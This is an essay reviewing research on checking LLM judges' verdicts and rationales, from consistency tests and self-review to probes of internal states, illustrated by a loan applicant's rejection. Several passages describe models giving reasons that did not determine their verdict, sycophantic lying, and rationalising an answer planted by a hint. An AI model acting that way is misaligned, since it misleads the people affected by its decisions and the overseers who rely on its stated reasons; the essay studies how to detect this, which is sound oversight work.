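*Beyond Calibration* (2026) recalls the classical argument that incoherent probabilities matter because they expose whoever holds them to a sure loss. Someone who treated the judge's numbers as fair prices would pay $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if Reyes can repay and $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if she can't. They would spend $1.25 and get back $1 either way. The $0.25 loss proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

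In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) ran this test on three small models acting as agents in a simulation of public opinion. Each agent read a claim, its own earlier probability for the claim and its neighbours' probabilities, then reported a new one. The test replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, so the prompt carried the same information. Over 2,304 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's paired answers added up to 1.18 on average. A total above 1 means that the model gave too high a probability to whichever statement it was shown.

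All three models also failed on 24 artificial cases with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the change a paraphrase caused, so ordinary sensitivity to wording doesn't explain it.

An easy repair is to average each answer with 1 minus the other. For Reyes, this gives (0.80 + 0.55)/2, or 0.675, for the claim and 0.325 for its negation. This averaging guarantees that the two add up to 1, whatever the original answers were. When Imel and Qi fed repaired answers back into the simulation, the final answers were more accurate than those from the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. They also point out that a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent. Such a model would pass this test on every loan application but give the lender no useful information.

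A single pair of runs can also mislead. If a judge answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random each time, its average answers to a claim and its negation sum to exactly 1, but the sum for a single pair is off by 0.3 on average. Telling noise from a lasting contradiction therefore takes several runs. *Latent Coherence* (2026) used several rewordings of each question to separate the two in leading models, and found no association between how long a model reasoned and how coherent its probabilities were.

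A language model judge whose probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1 may still give incoherent probabilities elsewhere. According to *Beyond Calibration*, people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive options add up to more than 1. A model that grades essays from A to E could have the same problem.

### Preferences that go in a circle

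Suppose a judge prefers essay A to essay B for its evidence, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its originality. Each rationale could be convincing, but no ranking of the essays fits all three verdicts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the idea of using such cycles to test judges back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who were studying human judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how serious the contradictions are by the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to make a ranking possible, which is one for these three essays.

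A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A cycle rate of 5% is far better than chance, but it still means that some essays' ranks depend on which comparisons the judge made. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures the rate separately for each document, which is more useful than an average to someone who wants to contest one result.

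Some definitions of inconsistency are too strict. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as a violation if a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C. Those judgements can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to matter may add up to one that does. *TrustJudge* also counts a judge as inconsistent for giving two essays the same score and then preferring one, even though two essays that both deserve 4 out of 5 needn't be equally good. Giving A a 4 and B a 3 and then preferring B is a real contradiction. These definitions matter because ties account for most violations, 85% to 90% according to an estimate cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters*.

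### Does the model stand by its reasons?

All these checks compare verdicts and ignore the rationales. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether models stand by the reasons they give. They asked four models whether a text was toxic and why, using texts from five datasets, and then asked two kinds of follow-up question:

- Are these reasons enough to justify your decision, or do you need more?
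- If you called the text toxic, is each reason enough by itself? If you called it non-toxic, are the other reasons enough when one is left out?

For more than 90% of the texts, Llama 3.3-70B's output confirmed that its full list of reasons was enough. Llama 3.1-8B's output did so for about 40% to 60% of the texts, but then gave extra reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B's output confirmed its reasons only three times across all five datasets.

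The models did worse when asked about single reasons. Mothilal and colleagues scored this from 0 to 1, giving high scores to models that confidently accepted each reason as sufficient and added nothing new. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 0.36. The other three averaged between 0.04 and 0.10, including the 70-billion-parameter model that had accepted its full lists of reasons.

I wouldn't read these low scores as proof of contradiction. The test assumes that any single reason for calling a text toxic must be enough, on the grounds that one violation makes a text harmful. But a comment might be toxic because it both mocks an accent and targets a particular person, when neither would be enough alone. A model could then be right to answer that one of these reasons is insufficient. The assumption fits the loan case better, since exceeding the lender's 40% limit is enough for rejection. If a model rejects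 Reyes because payments would be 45% of her income, then answers that this isn't enough, either it has misinterpreted the policy or the reason it gave wasn't the actual one.

The smaller models often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the follow-up question. Their scores therefore partly measure how well they follow instructions. Mothilal and colleagues also had no human ratings to compare the scores with.

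### Asking the model to review its own answer

The lender could show the model its rejection of Reyes and ask whether it was right, instead of comparing answers. Huang and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 by having models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. Accuracy fell for all four models they tested. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

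Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-review, but some stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the correct label, so the model could only change wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues used the labels in this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same everyday questions, but a lender would not have such labels. Huang and colleagues also found that a simple vote was more accurate than having several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine answers per question, debate reached 83.0% on school mathematics and voting reached 88.2%.

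Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the result on leading prompts and on randomness in how the model picks tokens. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field, but switched to a tropical forest when a prompt told it to find problems with its answer and improve it. When the prompt asked only whether the answer was the most appropriate one, the model kept its original answer.

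With neutral prompts and the randomness turned off, however, the gains were tiny. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% or 76.49%, depending on whether it gave its decision or its reasons first during the review. That is one or seven more right answers out of 1,221. In the original study, accuracy sometimes fell even with neutral wording. Huang and colleagues also tried the instruction "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", with the randomness off. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on everyday questions fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 81.5%, but Llama 2's fell from 64.0% to 24.0%.

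Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested five models on several tasks, including finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be hard to find but are easy to verify, because the model only has to substitute them into the formula. The results below come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and from two versions of Gemini Pro, which reasons before it answers. All figures are percentages of the questions in the set:

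| Model and task | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logical formulas | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
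| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

The small net gain in the last row combines many corrections with almost as many new errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34.2% of the answers right at first, but its review made more than a quarter of those wrong (9.3 percentage points). Among the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, only 53% were right after the review. In tests like this, a changed answer is a sign of a hard question, but it is little help in deciding which answer to trust.

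Stav and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain less from self-review because they already correct themselves while reasoning. Their study didn't compare self-review with a vote over the same number of answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection about computation still stands. In a test where the prompt supplied the correct answer, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer reasoning during self-correction accompanied lower accuracy in small models.

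These results support self-review for a lender when a written policy settles the case. The model can recalculate 45% and compare it with 40%, much as it can substitute values into a formula. There is less reason to expect self-review to help when the model grades an essay or decides whether a post is "harmful".

### Checking one step at a time

A more demanding check is whether each step follows from what came before. The LLMs that Mittal and Arike tested often failed to locate a planted error in a full solution, but they did better when they were shown a single step with the steps before it and had to decide whether that step followed. The reasoning model o4-mini caught 92.0% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10.4% of correct steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% but wrongly flagged 29.6%.

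Even a false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step is high for a long solution. The typical solution in this test had 13 steps. If o4-mini's mistakes were independent, checking every step would produce at least one false alarm in 76% of flawless solutions of that length.

Ordinary code doesn't make these arithmetic mistakes, so some systems translate the reasoning steps into a form that code can test. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) breaks a chain-of-thought into calculations, assumptions, deductions and a conclusion, and records which earlier steps each one relies on. For Reyes, code could recalculate 1,400 + 400 and 1,800/4,000, then check whether the ratio exceeds the limit of 0.40. An LLM still has to judge whether a step like "her job is secure because she works for the city" follows. If a step fails, the model gets a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

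VeryTrace uses one LLM call to extract the facts and rules from the original question, then another to translate the reasoning. If the translator took the rules from the reasoning instead, it might miss one that the reasoning had broken. For example, if the model left out the new loan and calculated Reyes's ratio as 35%, the translator might leave the loan out of the rule too, and the mistake would go undetected.

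When all its parts ran on the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, VeryTrace raised success on robot-planning tasks from 60.3% to 89.3%. It raised the number of competition mathematics problems solved from 25 to 27 out of 30, which could be due to chance. On questions about family relationships in short stories, it scored 70.0%, about the same as a simpler method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions (70.3%). Code handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps in mathematics but only 2.8% in the family stories, where LLMs did the rest. Many judgements about texts are more like the story questions than the mathematics problems.

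In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. If a lender applied a check with these error rates to 1,000 rationales, 100 of them flawed, the check would catch about 90 of the flawed ones but also reject about 103 sound ones. More than half of its rejections would therefore be wrong.

### When the translation is wrong

A false alarm can come from the translation rather than the reasoning. If the translator drops the words "including those on the new loan" from the lender's rule, Reyes's ratio becomes 35%, and a correct rejection looks like a mistake.

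In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two sources of error. Their system translates each chain-of-thought twice into Prolog, a programming language for logic. The first translation follows the text closely. For the second, the system restates each step in stricter terms before translating it. The system compares the two versions and treats large differences as a sign of a bad translation. For each remaining step, it checks whether the earlier premises could all be true while the new claim is false. If they could, the step doesn't follow, and the system can show a counterexample.

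In the first round, 53.4% of cases passed. Another 20.1% failed because the Prolog was malformed and 5.5% because the program did not run, so more than half of the initial failures were unrelated to the reasoning. After several rounds of correction, 81.4% passed.

These corrections mainly fix programs that are malformed or won't run, but a program that runs can still misstate the original text. Comparing two translations catches this only if they differ, and here the same LLM wrote both, so both may contain the same error. The system could also mistake a real gap in the reasoning for a translation error, because it attributes a failure to the translation if a small rewrite that fits the text removes the failure.

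On 240 reasoning traces that people had checked, SymDiag reached an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, higher than an LLM judge and the other methods compared. Cui and colleagues call a trace "faithful" if its answer is right and its steps contain no verifiable defect. Their definition describes soundness, and a sound trace can still be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### A valid argument need not be the real one

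A model can also give a valid argument that differs from an expert's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 false health claims, each with the scientific study it misrepresented. Professional fact-checkers had explained what was wrong with each claim. When a model called a claim incorrect, the researchers split its explanation into separate arguments, each identifying one fallacy. They compared these with the fact-checkers' arguments, then checked whether the unmatched ones were supported by the study, relevant to the claim and enough to justify the verdict.

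| Model | Arguments | Matched the expert's | Valid, including matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 80.3% |

The expert objected that one claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine generalised too hastily. The model made the same objection and added a second valid one, that the claim left out relevant evidence. Marking a rationale wrong because it differs from an expert's would therefore reject many good arguments.

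The high rates of validity are less certain than the low rates of matching. One of the researchers, who knew which model had written each argument, rechecked by hand those marked unsupported, which raised the share counted as supported by 12 to 32 points. The three models being tested also judged relevance and sufficiency.

GPT-5 called 84.9% of the claims incorrect without the study, and 74.6% with the full study and detailed instructions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share fell from 76.6% to 44.6%. The models evidently didn't need the study to reject most of these claims, perhaps because their training text debunked the claims or because the models lean towards rejecting health claims. An explanation that correctly cites a flaw in the study may therefore give a good reason that had little influence on the verdict.

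Consistency checks, self-review and step checks can show that an argument is coherent and valid, but not that it determined the answer. If the verdict in Reyes's case depended on the postcode, a rationale about 45% of her income could still pass all of them. One approach is to check the model's internal states for evidence of what determined the answer. Another is to stop the model from choosing the verdict at all.

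### Calculating the verdict from the reasons

Lyu and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with Faithful CoT, which Mittal and Arike describe as symbolic decomposition. The model writes its reasoning as a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. For Reyes, the program could be:

```
payments = 1400 + 400
ratio = payments / 4000
verdict = "REJECT" if ratio > 0.40 else "APPROVE"
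```

Here the verdict is certain to depend on the stated reason, and anyone can check this by changing 1400 to 1000, which changes the verdict to APPROVE. But the model still writes the program. If the lender hasn't set a limit, the model could write 0.40 for an applicant from one postcode and 0.50 for an applicant from another, and nothing in the program would show why.

Many judgements don't reduce to a formula like this. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) handles them by scoring arguments. One LLM writes arguments for and against a claim. A judge, which can be a different LLM, scores the strength of each argument from 0 to 1 and then compares each supporting argument with each opposing one, and code carries out the remaining steps.

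Take the claim "Reyes can afford this loan", with one argument for it (her steady job) and one against it (payments of 45% of income). Suppose the judge gives both a strength of 0.6, but finds the opposing argument stronger in four of five comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into ratings, assumes that argument a beats argument b with probability

θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b).

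This gives the opposing argument a rating of 0.8 and the supporting one 0.2. ART averages each rating with the original strength, which results in 0.7 and 0.4. It then calculates

α = Π(1 − s) over supporting arguments − Π(1 − s) over opposing arguments,

where s is an argument's strength and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Here α is 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3. When α is positive, the claim's score shrinks by that fraction. If it starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.35. The claim needs more than 0.5 to count as true, so Reyes is rejected.

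She can see exactly what the verdict depends on and how much would have to change to reverse it, which gives her something more definite to contest than a chain-of-thought would. If she persuaded the lender that the debt argument deserves only 0.3, α would be −0.1. A negative α moves the score up towards 1, in this case by a tenth of the remaining distance, so the score would rise to 0.55 and the verdict would become APPROVE.

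Readers can also find mistakes in a calculation that they can repeat. In the example that Wadhwa and colleagues publish, the supporting argument ends at 0.7 and the opposing one at 0.4, and the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Their own formula gives 0.65 for the claim, though the verdict is the same either way.

#### The price in accuracy

Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. With Llama 3.3 70B doing all the work, it was less accurate than simpler prompts:

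| Claims about | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | ART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 76.0% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| General knowledge needing several steps | 81.0% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Common misconceptions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 79.4% |

ART often did better than simpler prompts when a smaller model wrote the arguments and the 70-billion-parameter model judged them. But when Llama 3.1 8B judged its own arguments, its accuracy on the general-knowledge claims was 59.2%, compared with 73.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought. Making the trace more detailed by adding arguments for and against each argument cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy to between 56.0% and 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

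#### What remains hidden

ART makes the last step, from scores to verdict, traceable. The choice and scoring of the arguments are still prompt-based judgements, as are the feature scores in FakeSpotter and the scores that Proof-Before-Preference adds up. In ART, these judgements also have a large effect on accuracy. ArgLLM, an earlier method, combines arguments in the same way but scores each one without comparing it with its rivals. With Llama 3.3 70B on claims about common misconceptions, ArgLLM was right 68.4% of the time and ART 79.4%.

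A postcode could therefore influence the verdict through the scores. The judge might give Reyes's steady job a strength of 0.4 with her real postcode and 0.8 with another. The first score would lead to a rejection and the second to an approval, and the arithmetic would be correct both times. The trace would show the score but not why the judge chose it.

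## Can a model's internal states show that a verdict is wrong?

Internal states can show that a verdict is probably wrong, and reading them with a probe usually works better than asking the model. But probes still make many mistakes, and they do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Most also return only a score, so a lender could learn that Dana Reyes's rejection is doubtful but not what is wrong with it.

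### Training a probe

An LLM passes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. A probe takes one of these lists as its input. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced a probe called SAPLMA that estimates whether a sentence is true. They built it in three steps:

1. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts.
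2. They fed each sentence to an LLM and recorded the 4,096 numbers that one layer computed for the last token.
3. They trained a small neural network to turn those numbers into a probability that the sentence is true.

To check a new sentence, they ran it through the same, unchanged LLM and gave the probe the numbers from the same layer.

The researchers always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training. With the best of five layers, the probe was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. When they asked OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, the model was right only 54% of the time. An unusual word could still cause the probe to make an error. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 0.99 probability of being true, but gave "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which means the same, only 0.05.

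SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was 64% at best, partly because it labelled about 70% of the sentences true when only about half were. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to 0.88 improved accuracy to 71%, but Azaria and Mitchell needed labels for some of these sentences to choose the new threshold. GPT-4 judged 84% of the same sentences correctly without access to OPT's internal states, so a stronger model can be a better check than a probe.

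More recent studies have applied probes to LLM judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 64 open-weight judges on pairs of answers designed to mislead them. A small probe agreed with human preferences clearly more often than the judges' own verdicts did. This advantage largely disappeared on rubric-based tasks, where superficial features of the answers no longer predicted the human labels. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that the internal states of four judges before the verdict predict whether the verdict will change when the two answers swap places. Neither study establishes that the judges used the information the probes found.

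### Linking an answer to a judgement about it

LaaB, the method that Mi and colleagues developed, combines a probe with the model's opinion of its own answer. Its purpose is to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. During training, it works like this:

1. A first detector reads the internal states behind the model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
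2. The model sees its answer again and has to say whether it is right, yes or no.
3. A second detector reads the internal states behind this yes or no and estimates the probability that the judgement is right.
4. A logical rule converts the second estimate into another estimate for the original answer.

The rule follows from what the model's reply means. If the model says yes, the answer and the judgement are either both right or both wrong. If it says no, exactly one of them is right.

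Suppose a model rejects Reyes and then outputs "no" when asked whether that verdict is right. The second detector gives this "no" a 0.3 chance of being right. The rejection is right only if the "no" is wrong, so it has a 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 chance of being right. If the model had output "yes" and the second detector had again returned 0.3, the rejection would have a 0.3 chance of being right.

Suppose the first detector gave the rejection a 0.4 chance. Training penalises the gap between 0.4 and 0.7, as well as each detector's errors against the known answer. The detector that gives the true label a higher probability has more influence on the other. After training, LaaB uses only the first detector, so it no longer has to ask the model to judge itself.

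Mi and colleagues tested LaaB on four sets of factual questions. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for detecting right answers and the F1 score for detecting wrong ones. These are the averages over the four sets:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model | 61.24 | 66.06 | 69.42 | 47.27 |
| SAPLMA | 73.93 | 72.78 | 74.89 | 73.86 |
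| SAPLMA with LaaB | 75.20 | 73.87 | 76.39 | 74.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from reading the internal states, and the logical rule adds only 0.9 to 1.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, using only the second detector and the rule, as in the Reyes example, gives an average of 73.5, about the same as SAPLMA. Averaging both detectors gives 75.7, but nearly doubles the computation because the model has to judge every answer.

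The rule helps more with unfamiliar questions. When Mi and colleagues trained on three of the sets and tested on the fourth, SAPLMA averaged 65.8 and LaaB averaged 69.0. But both methods scored well below their usual levels. On the general-knowledge set MMLU, for example, LaaB fell from 71.8 to 59.3.

Unless a written policy settles each case, a lender would have no labels for the applicants it rejected, so the detectors would train only on approvals. The lender would also need access to the model's internal states, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

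### Training without labels

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, avoid labels by training a small network, called LOVER, to obey three logical rules. The LLM first writes several solutions to each problem. LOVER then reads the internal states for two versions of each solution, one ending "This is a true answer" and the other "This is a false answer", and gives each statement a probability. Training pushes these probabilities towards the following pattern:

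- For each solution, the two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is close to 0.
- Solutions with the same final answer get the same probabilities.
- Exactly one of the different final answers is right.

LOVER adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose seven runs reject Reyes and three approve her. If LOVER scores each rejection 0.25 and each approval 0.75, the totals are 1.75 and 2.25, so it picks APPROVE even though most runs rejected her.

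On school mathematics, the accuracy of the chosen answers was:

| | Majority vote | LOVER | Same network trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.1% |

Across all the main tests, LOVER beat majority voting by 3.3 points on average and reached about 95% of the accuracy of the version with labels. Much of its accuracy still depended on counting the solutions. When Wang and colleagues instead took the answer of the single highest-scoring solution, accuracy for Llama fell to 70.6%, below the majority vote.

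The third rule is a problem for judges that choose between two verdicts. When some runs return APPROVE and others REJECT, the rules require one verdict to be right but don't indicate which. LOVER would satisfy all three rules equally well if it swapped every 0.25 with 0.75. When every run returns the same verdict, the third rule treats that verdict as right. So if a postcode makes the model reject an applicant every time, the rule trains LOVER to score the rejection as correct. Wang and colleagues assume that at least one of the sampled solutions is right, which is reasonable for a strong model on school mathematics but harder to justify for a biased judge.

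### Reasoning can hide the signs of a mistake

LLM judges often reason before they give a verdict, which can make their mistakes harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, first tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer token to separate right answers from wrong ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ROC-AUC in percent, were:

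| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | ROC-AUC, direct | ROC-AUC, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 90.5% | 97.7% | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Everyday knowledge | 90.2% | 95.0% | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80.8% | 91.6% | 80.0 | 76.1 |

The model made fewer mistakes, but gave high probabilities to those it still made. Cheng and colleagues then compared eight detection methods across several models, datasets and styles of prompt. Detection got worse in 440 of 768 combinations (57%). About half would have got worse by chance if reasoning made no difference, so the effect is far from universal.

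Step-by-step prompting most weakened the methods that ask the model how certain it is. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film. With step-by-step prompting, it claimed to rely on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Methods that compare repeated answers were weakened less, because some of the runs still gave the right film.

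The comparison is slightly biased against chain-of-thought. Reasoning probably corrects the easiest mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder to detect for that reason alone. Reasoning also prevents more mistakes than a detector is likely to catch. In 1,000 of the science questions, the model would get about 95 wrong when answering directly and 23 when reasoning, so a detector would have to catch 72 of the 95 to match the benefit of reasoning.

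Cheng and colleagues left out trained probes such as SAPLMA because these often transfer poorly between tasks, so their results don't show how far reasoning would weaken a probe. But they found that reasoning significantly changed scores calculated from the model's internal states. A probe trained on direct answers may therefore not work for a lender whose judge reasons first.

### Checking the computation behind each step

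An alternative is to check each reasoning step. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) trained probes on individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The best probes were up to 85% accurate at classifying steps as correct or incorrect. However, the correct steps came from existing solutions and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so the probes could have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. They must have learned more than that, because using their signals to choose between possible next steps made the models' answers more accurate.

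Detecting a wrong step doesn't explain what caused it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, try to do both with a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. They replaced part of every layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate that part using only a few active features at a time. People can often interpret these features, such as one that is active when the model multiplies.
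2. For each reasoning step, they drew a graph of the computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and its links show how strongly each node influences another.
3. They kept the most influential parts of the graph and summarised them in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strong they were and how densely they were connected.
4. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

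A program labelled the steps for two artificial tasks, Boolean (true-or-false) expressions and arithmetic. For school mathematics, a larger Llama model labelled them and the researchers reviewed a substantial part by hand. The ROC-AUC for finding wrong steps was:

| | Best ordinary probe | Best method using output probabilities | CRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean expressions | 53.6 | 58.8 | 75.9 |
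| Arithmetic | 54.4 | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| School mathematics | 56.0 | 62.6 | 70.2 |

The ordinary probes did little better than chance (50). This is far below the 85% accuracy on errors that GPT-4o planted, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are subtler.

CRV was clearly the best method, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on for school mathematics. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also have to flag 79.6% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 steps were wrong, it would catch 47 or 48 of them and raise about 756 false alarms.

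The method also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on school mathematics, and one trained on school mathematics scored 45.8 on Boolean expressions, worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this for arithmetic (90.5) and school mathematics (70.6), but the score for Boolean expressions was still 10.7 points below that of a classifier trained on that task alone. A classifier trained on mathematics is therefore unlikely to work on loan decisions or essay grades without new labelled examples.

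#### Correcting a mistake from the inside

The graph's main advantage is that researchers can test the explanations they draw from it. In one case, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues used the graph to find an unusually active feature that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the right answer, 147.

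Changing the feature changed the step, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Zhao and colleagues corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. But these are individual cases, and suppressing a multiplication feature could make a model avoid multiplying even when it should. They present the corrections as a proof of concept and say that CRV requires too much computation for routine use.

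### A score without reasons

A probe trained on labels is itself a small supervised pipeline, so the argument about untraceable logic applies to it too. If the lender used a probe to check the model's verdict, it couldn't trace how either the verdict or the probe's score was produced.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) points out that correct answers are usually also the ones a model endorses when asked to judge them, so a probe could learn to detect endorsement instead of correctness. To separate the two, Lu looked at cases where they conflict. When the model's judgement was confident but mistaken, probes trained on correctness often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. If a model approved Reyes because it added $1,400 and $400 to get $1,500, and then confidently confirmed the sum, a probe like this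 might give the approval a high score and so miss the kind of mistake a lender most needs help to find.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a probe passes the usual tests but cannot distinguish the truth from the answer that the model's instructions prescribe. Only test cases where the two differ expose the problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on some early layers were almost perfect on simple factual sentences but got nearly everything backwards when the sentences contained "not". Probes on middle layers didn't have this problem, but a user could not have detected it in the early-layer probes from their scores on sentences without "not".

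Training probes on more varied examples can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on several ordinary kinds of truth didn't detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. A judge model may likewise represent a false statement that pleases a user differently from an ordinary factual mistake.

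Sometimes a probe fails because of a weakness in the model rather than in the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements so that the probes didn't have to transfer from one style to another. The probes still became worse at separating true from false as the text grew less like what the models had probably seen in training, even for questions the models answered correctly. A probe might therefore work worse on an applicant's misspelled letter than on a neatly written one.

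#### Which methods escape the problem?

SAPLMA has the same problem, because its score comes from thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning to a reader. A lender can still measure how often the score is right on cases with known answers, and use it to send doubtful verdicts to an employee. But the employee would have to find any mistake without help from the probe, and the score would give Reyes nothing specific to contest.

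LaaB has a readable rule, but the rule applies only during training. A lender that kept the second detector could trace one step. If the model says a rejection is wrong, and that judgement has a 0.3 chance of being right, then the rejection has a 0.7 chance of being right. The lender still couldn't trace where the 0.3 came from.

LOVER replaces labels with three rules that anyone can read. But many different properties of a model's internal states could satisfy those rules, and LOVER doesn't identify which one it uses, so its scores are as hard to interpret as SAPLMA's.

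CRV's classifier also learns from labels and returns a score, but CRV goes furthest because a researcher can trace the score to particular features, form a hypothesis about the mistake and test it by changing a feature. In Reyes's case, a researcher could look for a feature associated with her postcode, set it to zero and see whether the verdict changes. The explanation would still depend on a person interpreting the feature correctly, and it would describe the modified model, which only approximates the original. Zhao and colleagues' corrections also concern arithmetic, where the correct next operation is obvious. It is much harder to say which features should be active when a model decides whether an essay is original or a post is harmful.

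## Can internal states show that reasons were fitted to an answer already chosen?

Internal states can contain signs that a model fitted its reasons to an answer already chosen, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments where researchers planted the answer. Whether the reasons were fitted is a separate question from whether the verdict is right. Suppose a note in Dana Reyes's file says that a senior underwriter wants to reject her, and the model settles on REJECT because of the note. It then writes that her payments would be 45% of her income. The verdict is correct under the lender's rule and the reason is true, so a probe that detects mistakes should find nothing wrong. But if her payments had been 30% of her income, the model would have rejected her anyway and given another reason.

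### Probing before and after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call this motivated reasoning. They tried to detect it in Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and everyday knowledge. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint at each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag or an earlier reply attributed to the model. Nearly all the answers fell into three groups:

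- Motivated: the model gave the hinted answer, but had given a different one without the hint.
- Aligned: the model gave the hinted answer both times.
- Resistant: the model kept its own answer although the hint pointed elsewhere.

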